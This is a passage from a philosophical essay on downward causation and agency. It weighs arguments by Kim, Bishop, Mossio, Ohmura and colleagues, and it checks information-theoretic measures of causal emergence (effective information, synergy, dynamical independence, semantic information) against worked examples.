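The philosopher Robert Bishop instead denies that microscopic causes are sufficient. On his view, the microscopic laws define a range of possible motions, and higher-level conditions determine which one occurs. In a heated liquid, these conditions include the shape of the container, the flow of energy and, once they exist, the convection cells. The cells prevent the liquid from staying uniform and allow it to circulate. Bishop describes them as formal causes, which give the motion its structure without producing it. He can therefore reject the rule that A causes C whenever A causes B and B causes C,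 and so reject the circularity objection, which depends on that rule.

The microscopic laws may leave nothing for the convection cells to determine. Schmietendorf points out that synergetics assumes equations that fully specify the microscopic dynamics, and she considers Bishop's alternative speculative. *Efficient, Formal, Material, and Final Causes in Biology and Technology* takes a position similar to Bishop's, that causal closure requires counting the links between all levels.

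Kim could add the molecules of the container and the burner to his description, because a description of the liquid alone is incomplete without them. It wouldn't help Bishop if the laws determined only probabilities, because the microscopic state could still be enough to determine them. Bishop's proposal is also hard to test, because if convection cells supervene on the microscopic state, we can't compare two liquids that are alike in every microscopic detail but differ in whether they have the cells.

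### Causes within a level

Carl Craver and William Bechtel argued in 2007 that apparent cases of downward causation combine ordinary causation within a level with constitution, the relation between a whole and what makes it up. For example, when someone starts to play tennis, her muscle cells use more glucose. Her playing consists partly of muscle contractions, and contracting muscles use more fuel, so the increase does not require the playing as a whole to act on the cells.

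The same analysis works for a bacterium that swims towards aspartate. Its swimming consists partly of the turning of its flagella, which pushes the cell, receptors included, to where there is more aspartate. The aspartate then binds to the receptors and changes their activity. These steps explain the swimming's apparent effect on the receptors without any further action by the whole cell. The arrangement of the parts still matters, since flagella that were not attached to the cell could not move it. *Clarifying the relation between mechanistic explanations and reductionism* accordingly treats a whole mechanism as its parts together with their organisation.

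Craver and Bechtel's analysis explains the effects but leaves open whether macroscopic variables are causes. The philosopher James Woodward's interventionism offers a way to decide. Roughly, X causes Y if an intervention that changed X would change Y while other possible causes of Y stayed the same. In 2009, Christian List and Peter Menzies used a related idea against Kim. They took a cause to be something that makes the difference to whether the effect occurs, and argued that a macroscopic state can do this when its microscopic base does not.

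In the box of molecules, when the count is 3, the chance that it will fall at the next tick is 3/4, whichever three molecules are on the left. When the count is 2, the chance is 1/2. The count therefore makes a difference to the next count, while the exact list of molecules on the left makes no further difference once the count is fixed. If we extend List and Menzies's idea to probabilities, the count is a better candidate for the cause than the list.

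Michael Baumgartner objected that no one can carry out the intervention that Woodward's original account requires. Because the count supervenes on the list, an experimenter cannot change the count while holding the list fixed. Woodward responded in 2015 by no longer requiring experimenters to hold fixed the microscopic states on which a macroscopic variable supervenes. But every intervention on the count is then also an intervention on the list, so an experimenter can't tell from the results which of the two caused the effect.

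An experimenter can still change the list without changing the count. If swapping two molecules on opposite sides doesn't change the next count, details beyond the count are irrelevant to it. This doesn't refute Kim, who can reply that the lists all have the same effect. But biologists can use such tests to find out which macroscopic variables matter.

The box also shows that a macroscopic variable can make a difference at its own level without affecting any of the parts. Each molecule has a 1/4 chance of crossing at every tick, whatever the count. In *E. coli*, by contrast, each motor changes its behaviour with the concentration of CheY-P. Horibe and Suzuki need to show that the parts themselves respond to the macroscopic variable, and a general defence of macroscopic causes doesn't establish that.

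Flack's account supplies such a response. A macaque that behaves differently because it has estimated another's power is responding to something in its own brain. The estimate comes before the behaviour it influences, so the causation isn't circular, and each step is an ordinary cause. The exclusion objection doesn't undermine the account either, because Flack attributes the causation to the components. However, the account now describes parts that act on one another, partly through summaries of what the group has done, rather than a whole that acts on its parts.

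### Whether closure needs a whole that acts on its parts

An agent would need more than this if it could have goals of its own only if the whole acted on its parts. On Mossio and Bich's account, closure gives a system its goals. Closure can seem to require the whole to act on its parts, because each part of an organism exists only as a member of the whole. *What teleology (if any) does the Organisational Approach naturalise?* treats this apparent dependence as a problem that the organisational account inherits from Kant's idea of a natural purpose.

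Mossio and colleagues distinguish two ideas that biologists often conflate. They use "inter-level causation" for cases where something at one level affects a separate thing at another level, and "nested causation" for cases where a whole affects its own parts. They conclude that closure involves inter-level causation but does not require nested causation.

A wheel can roll, while half a wheel or a heap of the same molecules cannot, because rolling depends on how the molecules are related to one another. Mossio and colleagues therefore think that wheels have causal powers that loose molecules lack, but not that they have powers beyond those of their molecules as arranged. When a wheel rolls downhill, each molecule moves as it does because of gravity and the forces from its neighbours. Once we include those forces, adding that the molecule belongs to a wheel explains nothing more. This counts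 against Sperry's claim that the wheel carries its molecules along.

This is also how they answer the exclusion objection. The wheel and its arranged molecules are not competing causes, because the wheel is nothing more than those molecules in that arrangement. They call the wheel emergent only relative to other things, such as loose molecules or its surroundings. They accept that by this standard every chemical bond is emergent too. The standard is too broad to single out living things, so closure has to do that.

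They then argue that constraints act on their surroundings, not on their own parts. A convection cell draws in liquid from around it, which helps sustain the flow that maintains the cell. Once a molecule is inside the cell, its interactions with other molecules explain how it moves. The cell therefore maintains itself through its effect on its surroundings.

In the three-part cell, for example, the enzyme acts on fatty molecules, which are inside the cell but are not members of the closed set of constraints. At every step in the loop, one constraint affects some process. The membrane, enzyme and transporter depend on "the whole" only in the sense that they depend on one another.

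Mossio and colleagues would avoid nested causation even if they called the fatty molecules parts of the cell. The cell would then change some of its own parts, but it would do so because the enzyme joins them together. Regulation works the same way. If a cell makes more transporters when zinc runs low, some component has to respond to the shortage and another has to increase production. Neither step requires the whole cell to act as well.

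Mossio and colleagues leave open the possibility of nested causation and describe three ways to defend it. The first is to argue that the same parts obey different laws when they belong to a whole. The second is to prove that no description of the arranged parts could ever determine what the system does. The third is to treat talk of a whole acting on its parts as a useful shorthand for systems too complicated to describe completely. They found no compelling argument for the first two in biology, and the third would not reveal anything special about living things.

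*Biological Relativity Requires Circular Causality but Not Symmetry of Causation* supports downward causation more strongly, but defines it as the constraints higher levels impose on lower-level dynamics by setting many of the initial and boundary conditions. Closure can supply downward causation in this sense. For example, a cell's membrane affects the reactions inside the cell by keeping the molecules close together, but those reactions are not parts of the membrane.

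Agency therefore does not need downward causation in the strict sense, unless closure and regulation leave out something about agency. Horibe and Suzuki can keep a modest form of their requirement, in which some parts respond to quantities that summarise the states of many others. But this modest form, which a thermostat also satisfies, follows from Flack's kind of internal coarse-graining, so it adds no further test for a system to pass.

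### An attempt to give the whole its own law

Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency*, think an explanation of how an agent starts an action is missing. If every event in the brain has an earlier cause at the same level, they argue, we can trace the causes back indefinitely without finding anything that counts as the agent starting to act. They therefore look for a macroscopic law that can change what happens at the microscopic level.

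They begin with a result that resembles Kim's exclusion argument. Let x be the microscopic state of some parts, let X = b(x) be a macroscopic property that supervenes on it, and let v stand for the other variables at the base level. Suppose that the law for x and v mentions X:

x(t+1), v(t+1) = p(x(t), v(t), X(t))

Because X(t) is the same as b(x(t)), we can substitute one for the other:

x(t+1), v(t+1) = p(x(t), v(t), b(x(t))) = p′(x(t), v(t))

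X does not appear in the new law p′, so Ohmura and colleagues conclude that X is an epiphenomenon, meaning that it accompanies the microscopic events without affecting them.

Horibe and Suzuki accept that organisms respond to temperature, acidity and osmotic pressure, but regard this as an implementation detail that gives these quantities no causal power of their own. The same reasoning applies to the concentration of CheY-P, because we can rewrite any law about that concentration as a law about which CheY molecules carry phosphate. By this standard, the concentration has no downward influence on the flagellar motors, although they count bacteria as minimal agents.

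The mathematics is correct, but the conclusion seems too strong. The substitution shows that we can write the law without X, not that X makes no difference. The rewritten law for the motor still gives the same result for any two arrangements of phosphate with the same concentration. On List and Menzies's account, this would be a reason to call the concentration the cause.

Ohmura and colleagues avoid their own result by adding a variable, c, that does not supervene on x. They treat the macroscopic properties as numbered functions, each of which turns an input into an output. The variable c is an index sequence that lists the numbers of some of these functions in order, and so specifies an equation that the functions should satisfy. Feedback then adjusts the microscopic states until the equation holds. The sequence has its own law, P, which can replace one equation with another. Ohmura and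 colleagues call this a dual-laws model because p governs the microscopic states and P governs c.

Take two functions X and Y, where XY means "apply Y, then X". With simple made-up numbers, let

X(d) = 2d + 1

Y(d) = 3d + 1

The microscopic states are the numbers that define these functions: 2 and 1 for X, and 3 and 1 for Y. In a brain, they would be the strengths of connections between neurons. Suppose c specifies the equation XY = YX, so that the order of the two functions should not matter. At first it does:

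XY(d) = 2(3d + 1) + 1 = 6d + 3

YX(d) = 3(2d + 1) + 1 = 6d + 4

The feedback error is the difference between the two sides, which here is −1 for every input. For simplicity, feedback adjusts only Y in this example. If it changes Y to 3d + 2, both orders give 6d + 5, so the error disappears and the system stops changing.

Now suppose P changes c so that it specifies X = Y. This doesn't immediately change any of the numbers in X or Y, but it changes the error for an input d to (2d + 1) − (3d + 2), or −d − 1. Feedback then adjusts Y again until Y(d) = 2d + 1. If c had not changed, Y would have stayed at 3d + 2. How Y changes therefore depends on c as well as on the current values of X and Y.

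This answers Baumgartner's objection for c, because an experimenter could change c without changing the microscopic states of X and Y. Ohmura and colleagues identify P with the "I" that initiates action. In their model, c changes slowly enough for feedback to settle between changes. If c never changed, they say, the error would depend only on X and Y, and by their earlier result, X and Y would again be epiphenomena.

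They also claim that the model needs at least two functions, because a single function could not produce an error. This appears to be a mistake, because the equation XX = X contains only one function, and X(d) = 2d + 1 fails it, since XX(d) = 4d + 3. The claim would hold if a sequence could not repeat an index, but they do not state this restriction.

Ohmura and Kuniyoshi (2024), in *Mental causation in a physical world*, had already tested an earlier version of the feedback mechanism by training a neural network to convert one picture of a coloured letter into another. Two functions each replaced part of the picture's features, and the researchers added a penalty for cases where the order of the functions affected the result. The median difference between the two orders was 0.000176 with the penalty and 0.056 without it.

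The experiment shows that feedback can make two functions commute by adjusting the connections inside them. It doesn't show a whole acting on its parts in the sense the 2026 paper requires. The researchers chose the equation XY = YX and kept it throughout, so there was no law P. Their later result implies that the functions in this experiment were epiphenomena.

### Where the index sequence is stored

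The result about X does not apply to the sequence c, but only because c is not among the microscopic variables in x and v. However, any physical system that uses c has to store it, whether in neurons, molecules or computer memory. Let s be the microscopic state of whatever stores c. Then c is a function of s, just as X is a function of x.

In the example, s could be a switch. When it is off, the system aims at XY = YX, and when it is on, the system aims at X = Y. If Y is at 3d + 2, the system stays as it is when the switch is off and changes Y to 2d + 1 when the switch is on. We can now write a single law for the numbers in X and Y and the switch together. If the microscopic state includes the machinery that implements P, the law also covers changes in the switch. The substitution that removed X from the law then removes c too.

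Ohmura and Kuniyoshi (2025), in *Avoiding Epiphenomenalism in Theories of Consciousness*, agree that physical states represent c and determine how it changes. They also agree that a single-level dynamical system can express their model, once we replace its causal arrows with ordinary equations. But they reply that the equations leave out which things are causes and which are effects.

Ohmura and Kuniyoshi develop this reply in *Causal Stance* (2026). Newton's law f = ma relates force, mass and acceleration without specifying which of them an engineer can use to change another. In practice, an engineer can change an object's acceleration by applying a force but generally can't control the force by changing the acceleration, just as changing a thermometer's reading doesn't warm the room. They argue that Kim conflated physical determinism, on which earlier physical states determine later ones,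 with the causal closure of physics, which is a claim about causes. A system could then be deterministic in the language of physics while a causal description of it still included macroscopic causes.

This distinction is useful, and the model does contain an asymmetry, since turning the switch on changes Y but changing Y does not move the switch. However, the switch is not made up of the parts of X and Y, and in their 2024 paper Ohmura and Kuniyoshi themselves deny that this kind of influence is a whole acting on its own parts. One of their examples is a program in read-only memory that controls a physically separate processor.

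Ohmura and Kuniyoshi could reply that the error depends on X and Y, which share their physical parts with x and y, and they treat this sharing as what makes a cause intrinsic to the system. But once c is given, the error is a function of the microscopic states, so the original substitution applies to it. The influence of X and Y is therefore not independent of x and y. The influence of c is independent of them, but it comes from something other than the parts. Combining the two influences gives a good model of a controller with changeable instructions, but neither is an independent effect of a whole on its own parts.

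Ohmura and Kuniyoshi (2026) argue in *Whole-to-parts causation mechanism* that Kim did not consider systems with several macroscopic functions and feedback between levels. Having several functions makes no difference to Kim's argument by itself, because x and X can each stand for a list. Feedback makes no difference either if the complete microscopic state includes the feedback machinery.

In a follow-up, *Closure of Self-Determining System Based on Causal and Constitutive Relations*, Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi (2026) try to define a self-determining system without mentioning index sequences. They require a loop in which a mechanism's effects change what the mechanism consists of. A muscle can illustrate this. It turns nerve signals into force, and repeated exertion thickens its fibres and stiffens its tendon, which affects how much force it produces next time. The nerve signals are an external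 cause because they do not depend on anything in the loop.

Ohmura and colleagues argue that a mechanism of this kind must consist of at least two variables that can change independently, such as the fibres and the tendon. With only one, they say, constitution would be no more than supervenience, and Kim's argument would apply. But the muscle's way of producing force still supervenes on the fibres and tendon taken together, and we can combine the two into a single variable with several components. They allow such variables, and they call a similar regrouping trivial when they discuss how variables might consist of other variables, so it's hard to see why regrouping should matter here. The muscle's loop is possible for the simpler reason that exertion affects the muscle later, as in Bedau's account.

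The follow-up also sets self-maintenance aside and concerns only where the causes of action originate. A system could therefore count as self-determining in this sense without having anything to gain or lose by what it does. Ohmura and colleagues acknowledge in their earlier paper that it is not yet clear how a system would determine meaningful goals internally. P's independence makes this harder to explain, because an organism's goals must depend on its condition to help keep it alive. A hungry animal starts looking for food because its body lacks nutrients. If c represents the animal's current goal, its bodily state has to influence c. The equations in the dual-laws model do not include such an influence, and adding it would make P depend on the microscopic state.

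## Measures of macroscopic structure and what they can show

Researchers can also test whether macroscopic variables matter by measuring how much they do. Since 2013, several groups have proposed measures that can be calculated from a model or from recorded data. If one were reliably high for bacteria and low for heated liquids, it could replace much of the argument about wholes and parts.

### Effective information

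Hoel, Albantakis and Tononi (2013), in *Quantifying causal emergence shows that macro can beat micro*, proposed measuring causal influence by intervening on a model. We put the system into each of its possible states equally often and record which state comes next. Effective information, or EI, is the mutual information between the state we set and the state that follows:

EI = H(next) − H(next | set)

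H(next) is our uncertainty about the next state, in bits, if we don't know which state we set. H(next | set) is the average uncertainty that remains if we do know. EI is low when a system is noisy (one state can lead to many others) or degenerate (many states lead to the same one).

Suppose a system has four states. From states 1, 2 and 3 it moves to one of those three at random, and from state 4 it always returns to state 4. If we set each state equally often, each also comes next equally often, so H(next) is 2 bits. States 1, 2 and 3 each leave three equally likely outcomes, or 1.58 bits of uncertainty, while state 4 leaves none. The average is 1.19 bits, so EI is 2 − 1.19 = 0.81 bits.

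Now group states 1, 2 and 3 into a macroscopic state A, and call state 4 B. A always leads to A, and B to B. If we set A and B equally often, the uncertainty about the next state, H(next), is 1 bit. Knowing the starting state removes all of this uncertainty, so EI is also 1 bit. Hoel and colleagues call such an increase in EI over the microscopic level causal emergence.

Hoel and colleagues found larger gains in effective information (EI) in simulated networks. Grouping four noisy logic gates in pairs raised EI from 1.15 to 1.55 bits, and grouping nine neuron-like elements over both space and time raised it from 0.59 to 3.51 bits. Hoel and colleagues accept Kim's principle that an event does not have two separate sufficient causes, but they use it to argue against him. They conclude that where EI is highest at the macroscopic level, causation occurs at that level and not at the microscopic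 level.

Quanta Magazine's *A Theory of Reality as More Than the Sum of Its Parts* (2017) quotes Hoel as calling causal emergence a way of claiming that "your agent description is really real". But the four-state system also has causal emergence, and nobody would call it an agent, so the theory at most removes one reason for doubting that agents can be causes. Walker (2016), in *More is Not Just Different, its Causal*, welcomed the result but left open whether a macroscopic level can intervene on the microscopic one as well as score higher on a causal measure.

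### Where the gain comes from

In the four-state system, the whole gain comes from a change in how often we set each state. State 4 gets a quarter of the trials before the grouping and half afterwards. If it had kept its quarter, the EI of the grouped system would have stayed at 0.81 bits. Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020), in *Reconciling emergences*, point out that, in general, if the grouped states inherit their probabilities from the detailed ones, a summary can never share more information with its own future than the full state shares with its future. They also object that setting every state equally often gives weight to states the system may never visit.

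Hoel's defence is that a macroscopic experiment should treat macroscopic alternatives equally. Someone testing a light switch compares "on" with "off" and does not weight them by the number of atoms involved. That is reasonable for a light switch, but it means EI describes what a system would do under a chosen set of experiments, which may differ from what it normally does. *Consilience in Causation* gives the theory some support by reporting cases of causal emergence under every measure of causation tested, and under different choices of how often to set each state.

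Setting a macroscopic state can also be ambiguous. In the box of four molecules, where one random molecule crosses to the other half at each tick, five arrangements put a majority on the left. If all four molecules are on the left, the majority is certain to remain after the next tick. In each of the other four arrangements, it has only a 1/4 chance of remaining. Setting the box to "majority on the left" therefore has no definite effect until someone decides how often to use each arrangement. Hoel and colleagues use all five equally often, which gives the majority a 2/5 chance of remaining, although no single arrangement has that probability.

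Grouping can also hide a difference that matters. Suppose states 1 and 2 each lead back to themselves with probability 0.7 and to each other with probability 0.3, while state 3 always leads back to itself. EI is just under 1 bit for the three states and exactly 1 bit when we group states 1 and 2. The grouped description is therefore better by this measure, even though states 1 and 2 usually lead to different outcomes.

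Finding the best grouping is also hard in practice, because the sixteen lists for the box can be grouped in more than ten billion ways, and real systems have far more states. *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a neural network that learns a grouping from data by maximising EI. This makes the search more practical, but it doesn't answer the other objections.

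### Hoel's revised theory

In *Quantifying emergent complexity*, Hoel (2026) accepts that the original theory relied too heavily on EI and its assumptions. One version of his new score divides EI by its largest possible value for that number of states, so it runs from 0 to 1. If eight states form two groups of four, and each state leads at random to any member of its own group, EI is 1 bit both before and after grouping, but the new score rises from 0.33 to 1. Hoel also reports that the revised theory can detect gains when states are weighted by how often they occur in the system's normal behaviour.

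In the revised theory, Hoel follows a path of increasingly coarse groupings and credits each step with what it adds to the score, rather than picking a single best level. He calls the spread of these gains across the steps emergent complexity. He compared two similar eight-state systems, each divided into two groups of four states. In the first, the members of each group were interchangeable, most of the gain came at the last step, and emergent complexity was 1.67 bits. In the second, one member of each group behaved differently, intermediate groupings contributed more, and emergent complexity was 2.56 bits. The microscopic level makes its own causal contribution in this version, so Hoel no longer has to say that it makes none.

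For the box of four molecules, the two versions of the theory favour different descriptions:

| Description of the box | Number of states | EI | Revised score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full list | 16 | 2.00 bits | 0.50 |
| The number on the left | 5 | 1.47 bits | 0.63 |
| Whether that number is odd or even | 2 | 1.00 bit | 1.00 |
| Whether the left half has a majority | 2 | 0.01 bits | 0.01 |

The full list has the highest EI, so none of these summaries shows causal emergence under the original theory. Under the revised theory, odd-or-even gets a perfect score, although whether the number is odd or even does not affect any molecule's chance of crossing. Horibe and Suzuki need some part to respond to the macroscopic variable, and a perfect score therefore does not imply what they need.

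Both versions also depend on uncertainty at the microscopic level. If every microscopic state led to exactly one next state, and no two led to the same one, grouping could not improve either score. Hoel replies that only a closed model of the entire universe would meet this condition, and that most scientific models contain some noise or some degeneracy, where different causes share an effect. That seems right about the models, but it means that a high score may partly reflect how noisy the parts are. *Consilience in Causation* finds that causal emergence increases with noise and degeneracy at the microscopic level. *Emergence* (2025), a review, reports that multicellular organisms generally show more causal emergence than single-celled ones, but this is hard to interpret because the parts of multicellular organisms may be noisier or more interchangeable.

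### Information that only the whole carries

Rosas and colleagues compare a macroscopic variable with individual parts. Their theory starts from partial information decomposition, which divides the information that several sources carry about a target into different kinds. Two thermometers in one room carry mostly redundant information about its temperature, since either would be enough. Information is unique if only one source carries it, and synergistic if the sources carry it only together, as when two people each know half of a password.

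Let V be a macroscopic variable that supervenes on the parts of a system. Rosas and colleagues call V causally emergent if it carries unique information about the system's future, meaning information that no part carries alone. They call this downward causation if the information concerns the future of a particular part, and causal decoupling if it concerns the future of V itself or of another collective property.

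Their simplest example of downward causation uses only two bits, X₁ and X₂, each of which starts as 0 or 1 at random. At the next step, X₁ becomes the exclusive-or of the two, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match, and X₂ becomes a new random bit. Suppose we know only that X₁ is 0. The next X₁ will be 0 if X₂ is 0 and 1 if X₂ is 1, so we can't do better than guess. Knowing only X₂ doesn't help either. But the parity of the pair, V, which is odd when exactly one bit is 1, predicts the next X₁ perfectly.

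For large systems, Rosas and colleagues use a simpler test, which subtracts what the parts predict separately from what V predicts. With a prime for the next step, the two-bit system gives

I(V; X₁′) − I(X₁; X₁′) − I(X₂; X₁′) = 1 − 0 − 0 = 1 bit

Any value above zero establishes downward causation in their sense. They also define a downward causation index for the whole system, which sums the synergistic information that the present parts carry about the future of individual parts. For these two bits, the index is also 1 bit.

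This doesn't refute Kim, who included the relations among the parts in the microscopic base. The two bits together predict the next X₁ as well as their parity does. The test compares the parity with each bit alone, so it measures how far the parts have to act in combination.

The box of molecules gives the opposite result. Odd-or-even is causally emergent because it perfectly predicts its own next value, and no single molecule's position helps to predict it. But it doesn't help to predict where any individual molecule will be, so Rosas and colleagues would call this causal decoupling without downward causation. Hoel's revised score doesn't distinguish between the two.

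The result also depends on what we count as a part. We could describe the two-bit system by its parity and X₂, which together determine X₁. Parity is then one of the parts, and it carries all the information about the future by itself. There is then no synergy and hence no downward causation, although only the description has changed. Rosas and colleagues accept that emergence is always relative to a chosen set of parts. They suggest that systems showing emergence under every reasonable choice might have a stronger kind of it.

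The simpler test can also miss the summaries an organism is most likely to use. Suppose a heater follows the majority of three sensors, each of which has a 90 per cent chance of being right about whether a room is cold. If the room is equally often cold and warm, and changes unpredictably between steps, the majority provides 1 bit of information about what the heater does next. Each sensor provides about 0.56 bits, because it usually agrees with the majority. The subtraction gives 1 − 1.69 = −0.69, so the heater fails the test even though it responds only to the majority. Rosas and colleagues warn that redundancy can hide emergence and that a negative value is inconclusive. The exclusive-or passes easily, but it is a poor summary for an organism because changing a single bit reverses it. A majority is much less sensitive to errors, which is one of the advantages of summarising that Flack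 describes.

A researcher could avoid counting the shared information several times by calculating the full decomposition. However, it has several competing formulas, and the number of terms grows so fast with the size of the system that current methods can handle only fairly small ones.

### Simulated particles, flocks and a monkey's arm

Rosas and colleagues applied their tests to three more complicated systems. In the Game of Life, they set two moving patterns, or "particles", on a collision course in a grid of 225 squares and ran the rules for 1,000 steps. V recorded which types of particle were present. The test for causal emergence resembles the one for downward causation but concerns how well V predicts its own future. It gave 0.58 bits, so V passed. V carried at most 0.009 bits about the future of any single square and 0.99 bits about its own. Rosas and colleagues concluded that the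 particles may be causally decoupled from the squares.

The next system was a simulated flock of ten birds, each of which flew towards the centre of the flock, matched its neighbours' direction and avoided its closest neighbour. V was the position of the flock's centre. The test detected causal emergence only at intermediate strengths of avoidance. With very strong avoidance, the flock broke up and its centre became unpredictable. With weak avoidance, the individual birds carried so much redundant information about the centre that the test was inconclusive.

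The researchers also used recordings from 64 electrodes on the surface of a macaque's brain while the monkey reached for things. V was a prediction of the monkey's wrist position, calculated from the electrode signals. Over an interval of 8 milliseconds, the test for emergence gave 1.275, while V's information about the future signal of any one electrode was at most 0.049. V continued to pass the test over intervals of up to about 0.2 seconds. When the researchers shuffled the wrist positions in time before fitting the prediction, the test value was significantly lower.

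These results suggest that the monkey's movement depends on combinations of signals from across its brain. But the researchers built V by training a program to predict the wrist's movement, so the result doesn't show that any neuron uses V. The electrodes also pick up only part of the brain's activity, while the theory assumes the researcher observes the whole system. Rosas and colleagues tested for emergence in all three systems, and for decoupling in the Game of Life and the macaque, but report no values for downward causation itself.

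### Variables with laws of their own

Barnett and Seth (2023), in *Dynamical independence*, ask whether a macroscopic variable can be predicted from its own past as well as from the past of the whole system. A variable V is dynamically independent of the microscopic state X if

I(V′; X past | V past) = 0

This means that once we know the history of V, the microscopic history adds no information about what V will do next. The quantity on the left-hand side, called transfer entropy, also measures how far a variable falls short of dynamical independence. The number of molecules on the left of the box is dynamically independent, but whether they form a majority is not. If we know only whether there is a majority now, the full list gives us another 0.31 bits of information about whether there will be one at the next tick.

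For a system that moves randomly between a finite number of states, lumpability gives an exact condition for groups of states to follow a law of their own. For any two groups A and B, the probability of moving into B must be the same from every state in A. In the four-state system, states 1, 2 and 3 all stay within their group with probability 1, so the grouping is lumpable. If we group state 3 with state 4 instead, the condition fails because state 3 leads to state 1 or 2 with probability 2/3, while state 4 never does.

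Rosas and others (2024), in *Software in the natural world*, extend this idea to what a system computes. They group histories that lead to the same predictions about the future. Each group is a state of the smallest machine that predicts the process as well as possible. A macroscopic process is computationally closed if its machine is a coarse-graining of the microscopic one, so that the state of the microscopic machine always determines the state of the macroscopic machine. They compare such a process to software, whose next step a programmer can predict without following every voltage in the computer.

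The number of molecules on the left is computationally closed, because the present list determines the number and the number's own machine needs nothing else. The majority is not computationally closed. Suppose three molecules are on the left. If there were two a moment ago, the left has just gained its majority, and if there were four, it already had one. Someone who sees only the history of the majority should make different predictions in these two cases, although the present list can be the same in both.

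Hoel objects that lumpability and closure show only that a macroscopic description is valid, not that it adds anything to the system's causal workings. For example, grouping all of a system's states together gives a perfectly lumpable description in which nothing ever happens. These methods give a precise meaning to the claim that a level has its own dynamics, but systems that aren't agents can have such levels too. The slow mode of a heated liquid, for instance, comes close to having its own law once the fast modes have settled.

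A variable that guides a bacterium also has to respond to food outside the cell, so it shouldn't be independent of everything else. Rosas and colleagues describe a variant by Chang and colleagues that allows for this. A variable that summarises the system's own states must be enough to predict its own future, and it must also carry information about the surroundings. This is closer to what an agent needs, although a thermostat's reading might also meet these requirements.

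### Autonomy in simulated agents

Many of an organism's macroscopic variables are not averages. Marshall, Albantakis and Tononi (2018), in *Black-boxing and cause-effect power*, argue that averaging suits parts that are roughly alike but would hide the differences between a cell's specialised parts. They treat groups of unlike parts as black boxes and define each box's state by its output alone. A neuron, for example, counts as firing or not firing, whatever else is happening inside it.

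Marshall and colleagues use integrated information, or Φ, which measures how much a system's causal structure would change if it were cut into parts. Φ is zero if any part is unconstrained by the rest. They look for the boundary and scale at which Φ reaches a local peak, and treat these as properties of the system itself. In a simplified model of the yeast cell cycle, they found stable peaks at macroscopic scales. This could help with the requirement that an agent be an individual whose boundary doesn't depend on an observer. However, their examples of systems with high Φ also include networks of simple logic gates, so a high Φ can't show that a system has anything to gain from what it does.

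Albantakis (2021), in *Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata*, compared a range of proposed measures in simulated agents. She used artificial evolution to produce small networks that could solve a navigation task, which either did or did not require memory. Separate runs produced successful agents with very different internal structures, so she could distinguish measures that reflect the demands of the task and the agents' behaviour from those that reflect how an agent works inside.

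If two agents behave alike, only measures of their internal organisation can reveal a difference between them, so an account of autonomy based on internal organisation needs such measures. But in experiments that evolve networks to perform a task, the experimenter chooses the task and decides which networks reproduce, so an agent could have a highly integrated network and still be solving a problem that matters only to the experimenter.

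The exclusive-or is a simpler example. An engineer can build the two-bit system from an exclusive-or gate, a source of random bits and some memory. The system passes the test for downward causation with the highest value possible for a single bit. Yet the gate does not depend on its output being right, and it serves the purposes of whoever uses the circuit. These measures can show that a system has a particular kind of macroscopic structure, but not whose goal that structure serves.

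### Adding survival to the measure

*Semantic Information, Autonomous Agency and Non-Equilibrium Statistical Physics* (Kolchinsky and Wolpert, 2018) defines semantic information as the information a system has about its environment that is causally necessary for the system to continue existing. The paper measures it by comparing the system's normal viability with its viability when the correlations between the system and its environment are scrambled. A system counts as more viable if the entropy of its state is lower after a chosen time, because a dead organism can end up in far more states than a living one.

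Suppose a forager can look for food on the left or the right, and an internal marker points to the correct side 90 per cent of the time. If the forager finds food, it ends up in one living state. If it doesn't, it decays into any of 1,024 dead states with equal probability. The entropy of its final state is 1.47 bits. If the marker is scrambled, the forager finds food only half the time and the entropy rises to 6 bits, so the information contributes 4.53 bits of viability.

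The marker carries 0.53 bits about the food, all of it semantic information. If the forager also kept a perfect record of whether the sky was cloudy, and cloudy and clear skies were equally likely and unrelated to the food, it would have 1.53 bits of information about its environment. The semantic part would still be 0.53 bits, because scrambling the weather record would not affect the forager's survival.

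This excludes the exclusive-or gate, as long as nobody discards the gate when its output is wrong. It also adds the term for survival that Nakamura and Kobayashi's theory of chemotaxis lacks, so a cell would get credit for approaching sugar but not for approaching a useless chemical. A guided missile's information about its target has negative value, because using that information destroys the missile.

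Survival is not always a good stand-in for what an organism is trying to do. A Pacific salmon uses information about the smell of its home river to swim upstream, where it breeds and dies. If we measure its viability over the following month, we may well find that the information shortened its life, yet swimming upstream is one of the clearest examples of goal-directed behaviour in animals. One could measure the survival of the salmon's lineage instead, but then the goal would no longer belong to the individual fish. The result also depends on where the researcher draws the system's boundary and how long they follow it.

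An artificial system can also depend on information for its survival without having a goal of its own. For example, an owner might repair a robot vacuum cleaner as long as it keeps finding dirt and scrap it if it doesn't. Scrambling the robot's information about the room would soon get it scrapped, so the information counts as semantic. But the clean floor is the owner's goal, and the owner maintains the robot. To tell the robot from a bacterium, we need to know what repairs the system as well as whether it survives, and closure of constraints covers the repairs. The bacterium uses the food it finds to rebuild the receptors and motors that helped it find the food, while the robot produces none of its own parts.

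## Agency as a description made by an observer

To use any of these measures, a researcher has to choose something, such as the parts, the boundary or the quantity to predict. Some philosophers and scientists think that agency also depends on choices like these. The best-known view of this kind comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished three ways of predicting what a system will do. From the physical stance, we work from what the system is made of and the laws of physics. From the design stance, we assume that it works as designed, so we expect an alarm clock to ring at the set time whatever is inside it. From the intentional stance, we attribute beliefs and desires to the system and predict that it will do what makes sense given those beliefs and desires. For example, someone who knows nothing about a chess program's code can still expect it to capture an undefended queen.

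On Dennett's view, a system is an agent to the extent that the intentional stance is useful for understanding it. Describing a rock rolling downhill as wanting to reach the bottom doesn't help, because we can already predict its path from gravity and the shape of the slope. The stance helps a little with a thermostat and far more with a cheetah. This doesn't make agency a matter of opinion, because predictions made from the stance can fail. But the stance works as well for a robot vacuum cleaner as for many animals, whether or not the robot's goal is its own.

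### Regulators as models

In "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system" (1970), Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published a theorem that seemed to connect a system's successful behaviour with something inside it. They counted a regulator as optimal if it made the outcome as predictable as possible. As *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026) summarises the result, the simplest optimal regulator must be a homomorphic image (roughly, a simplified copy) of the system it regulates.

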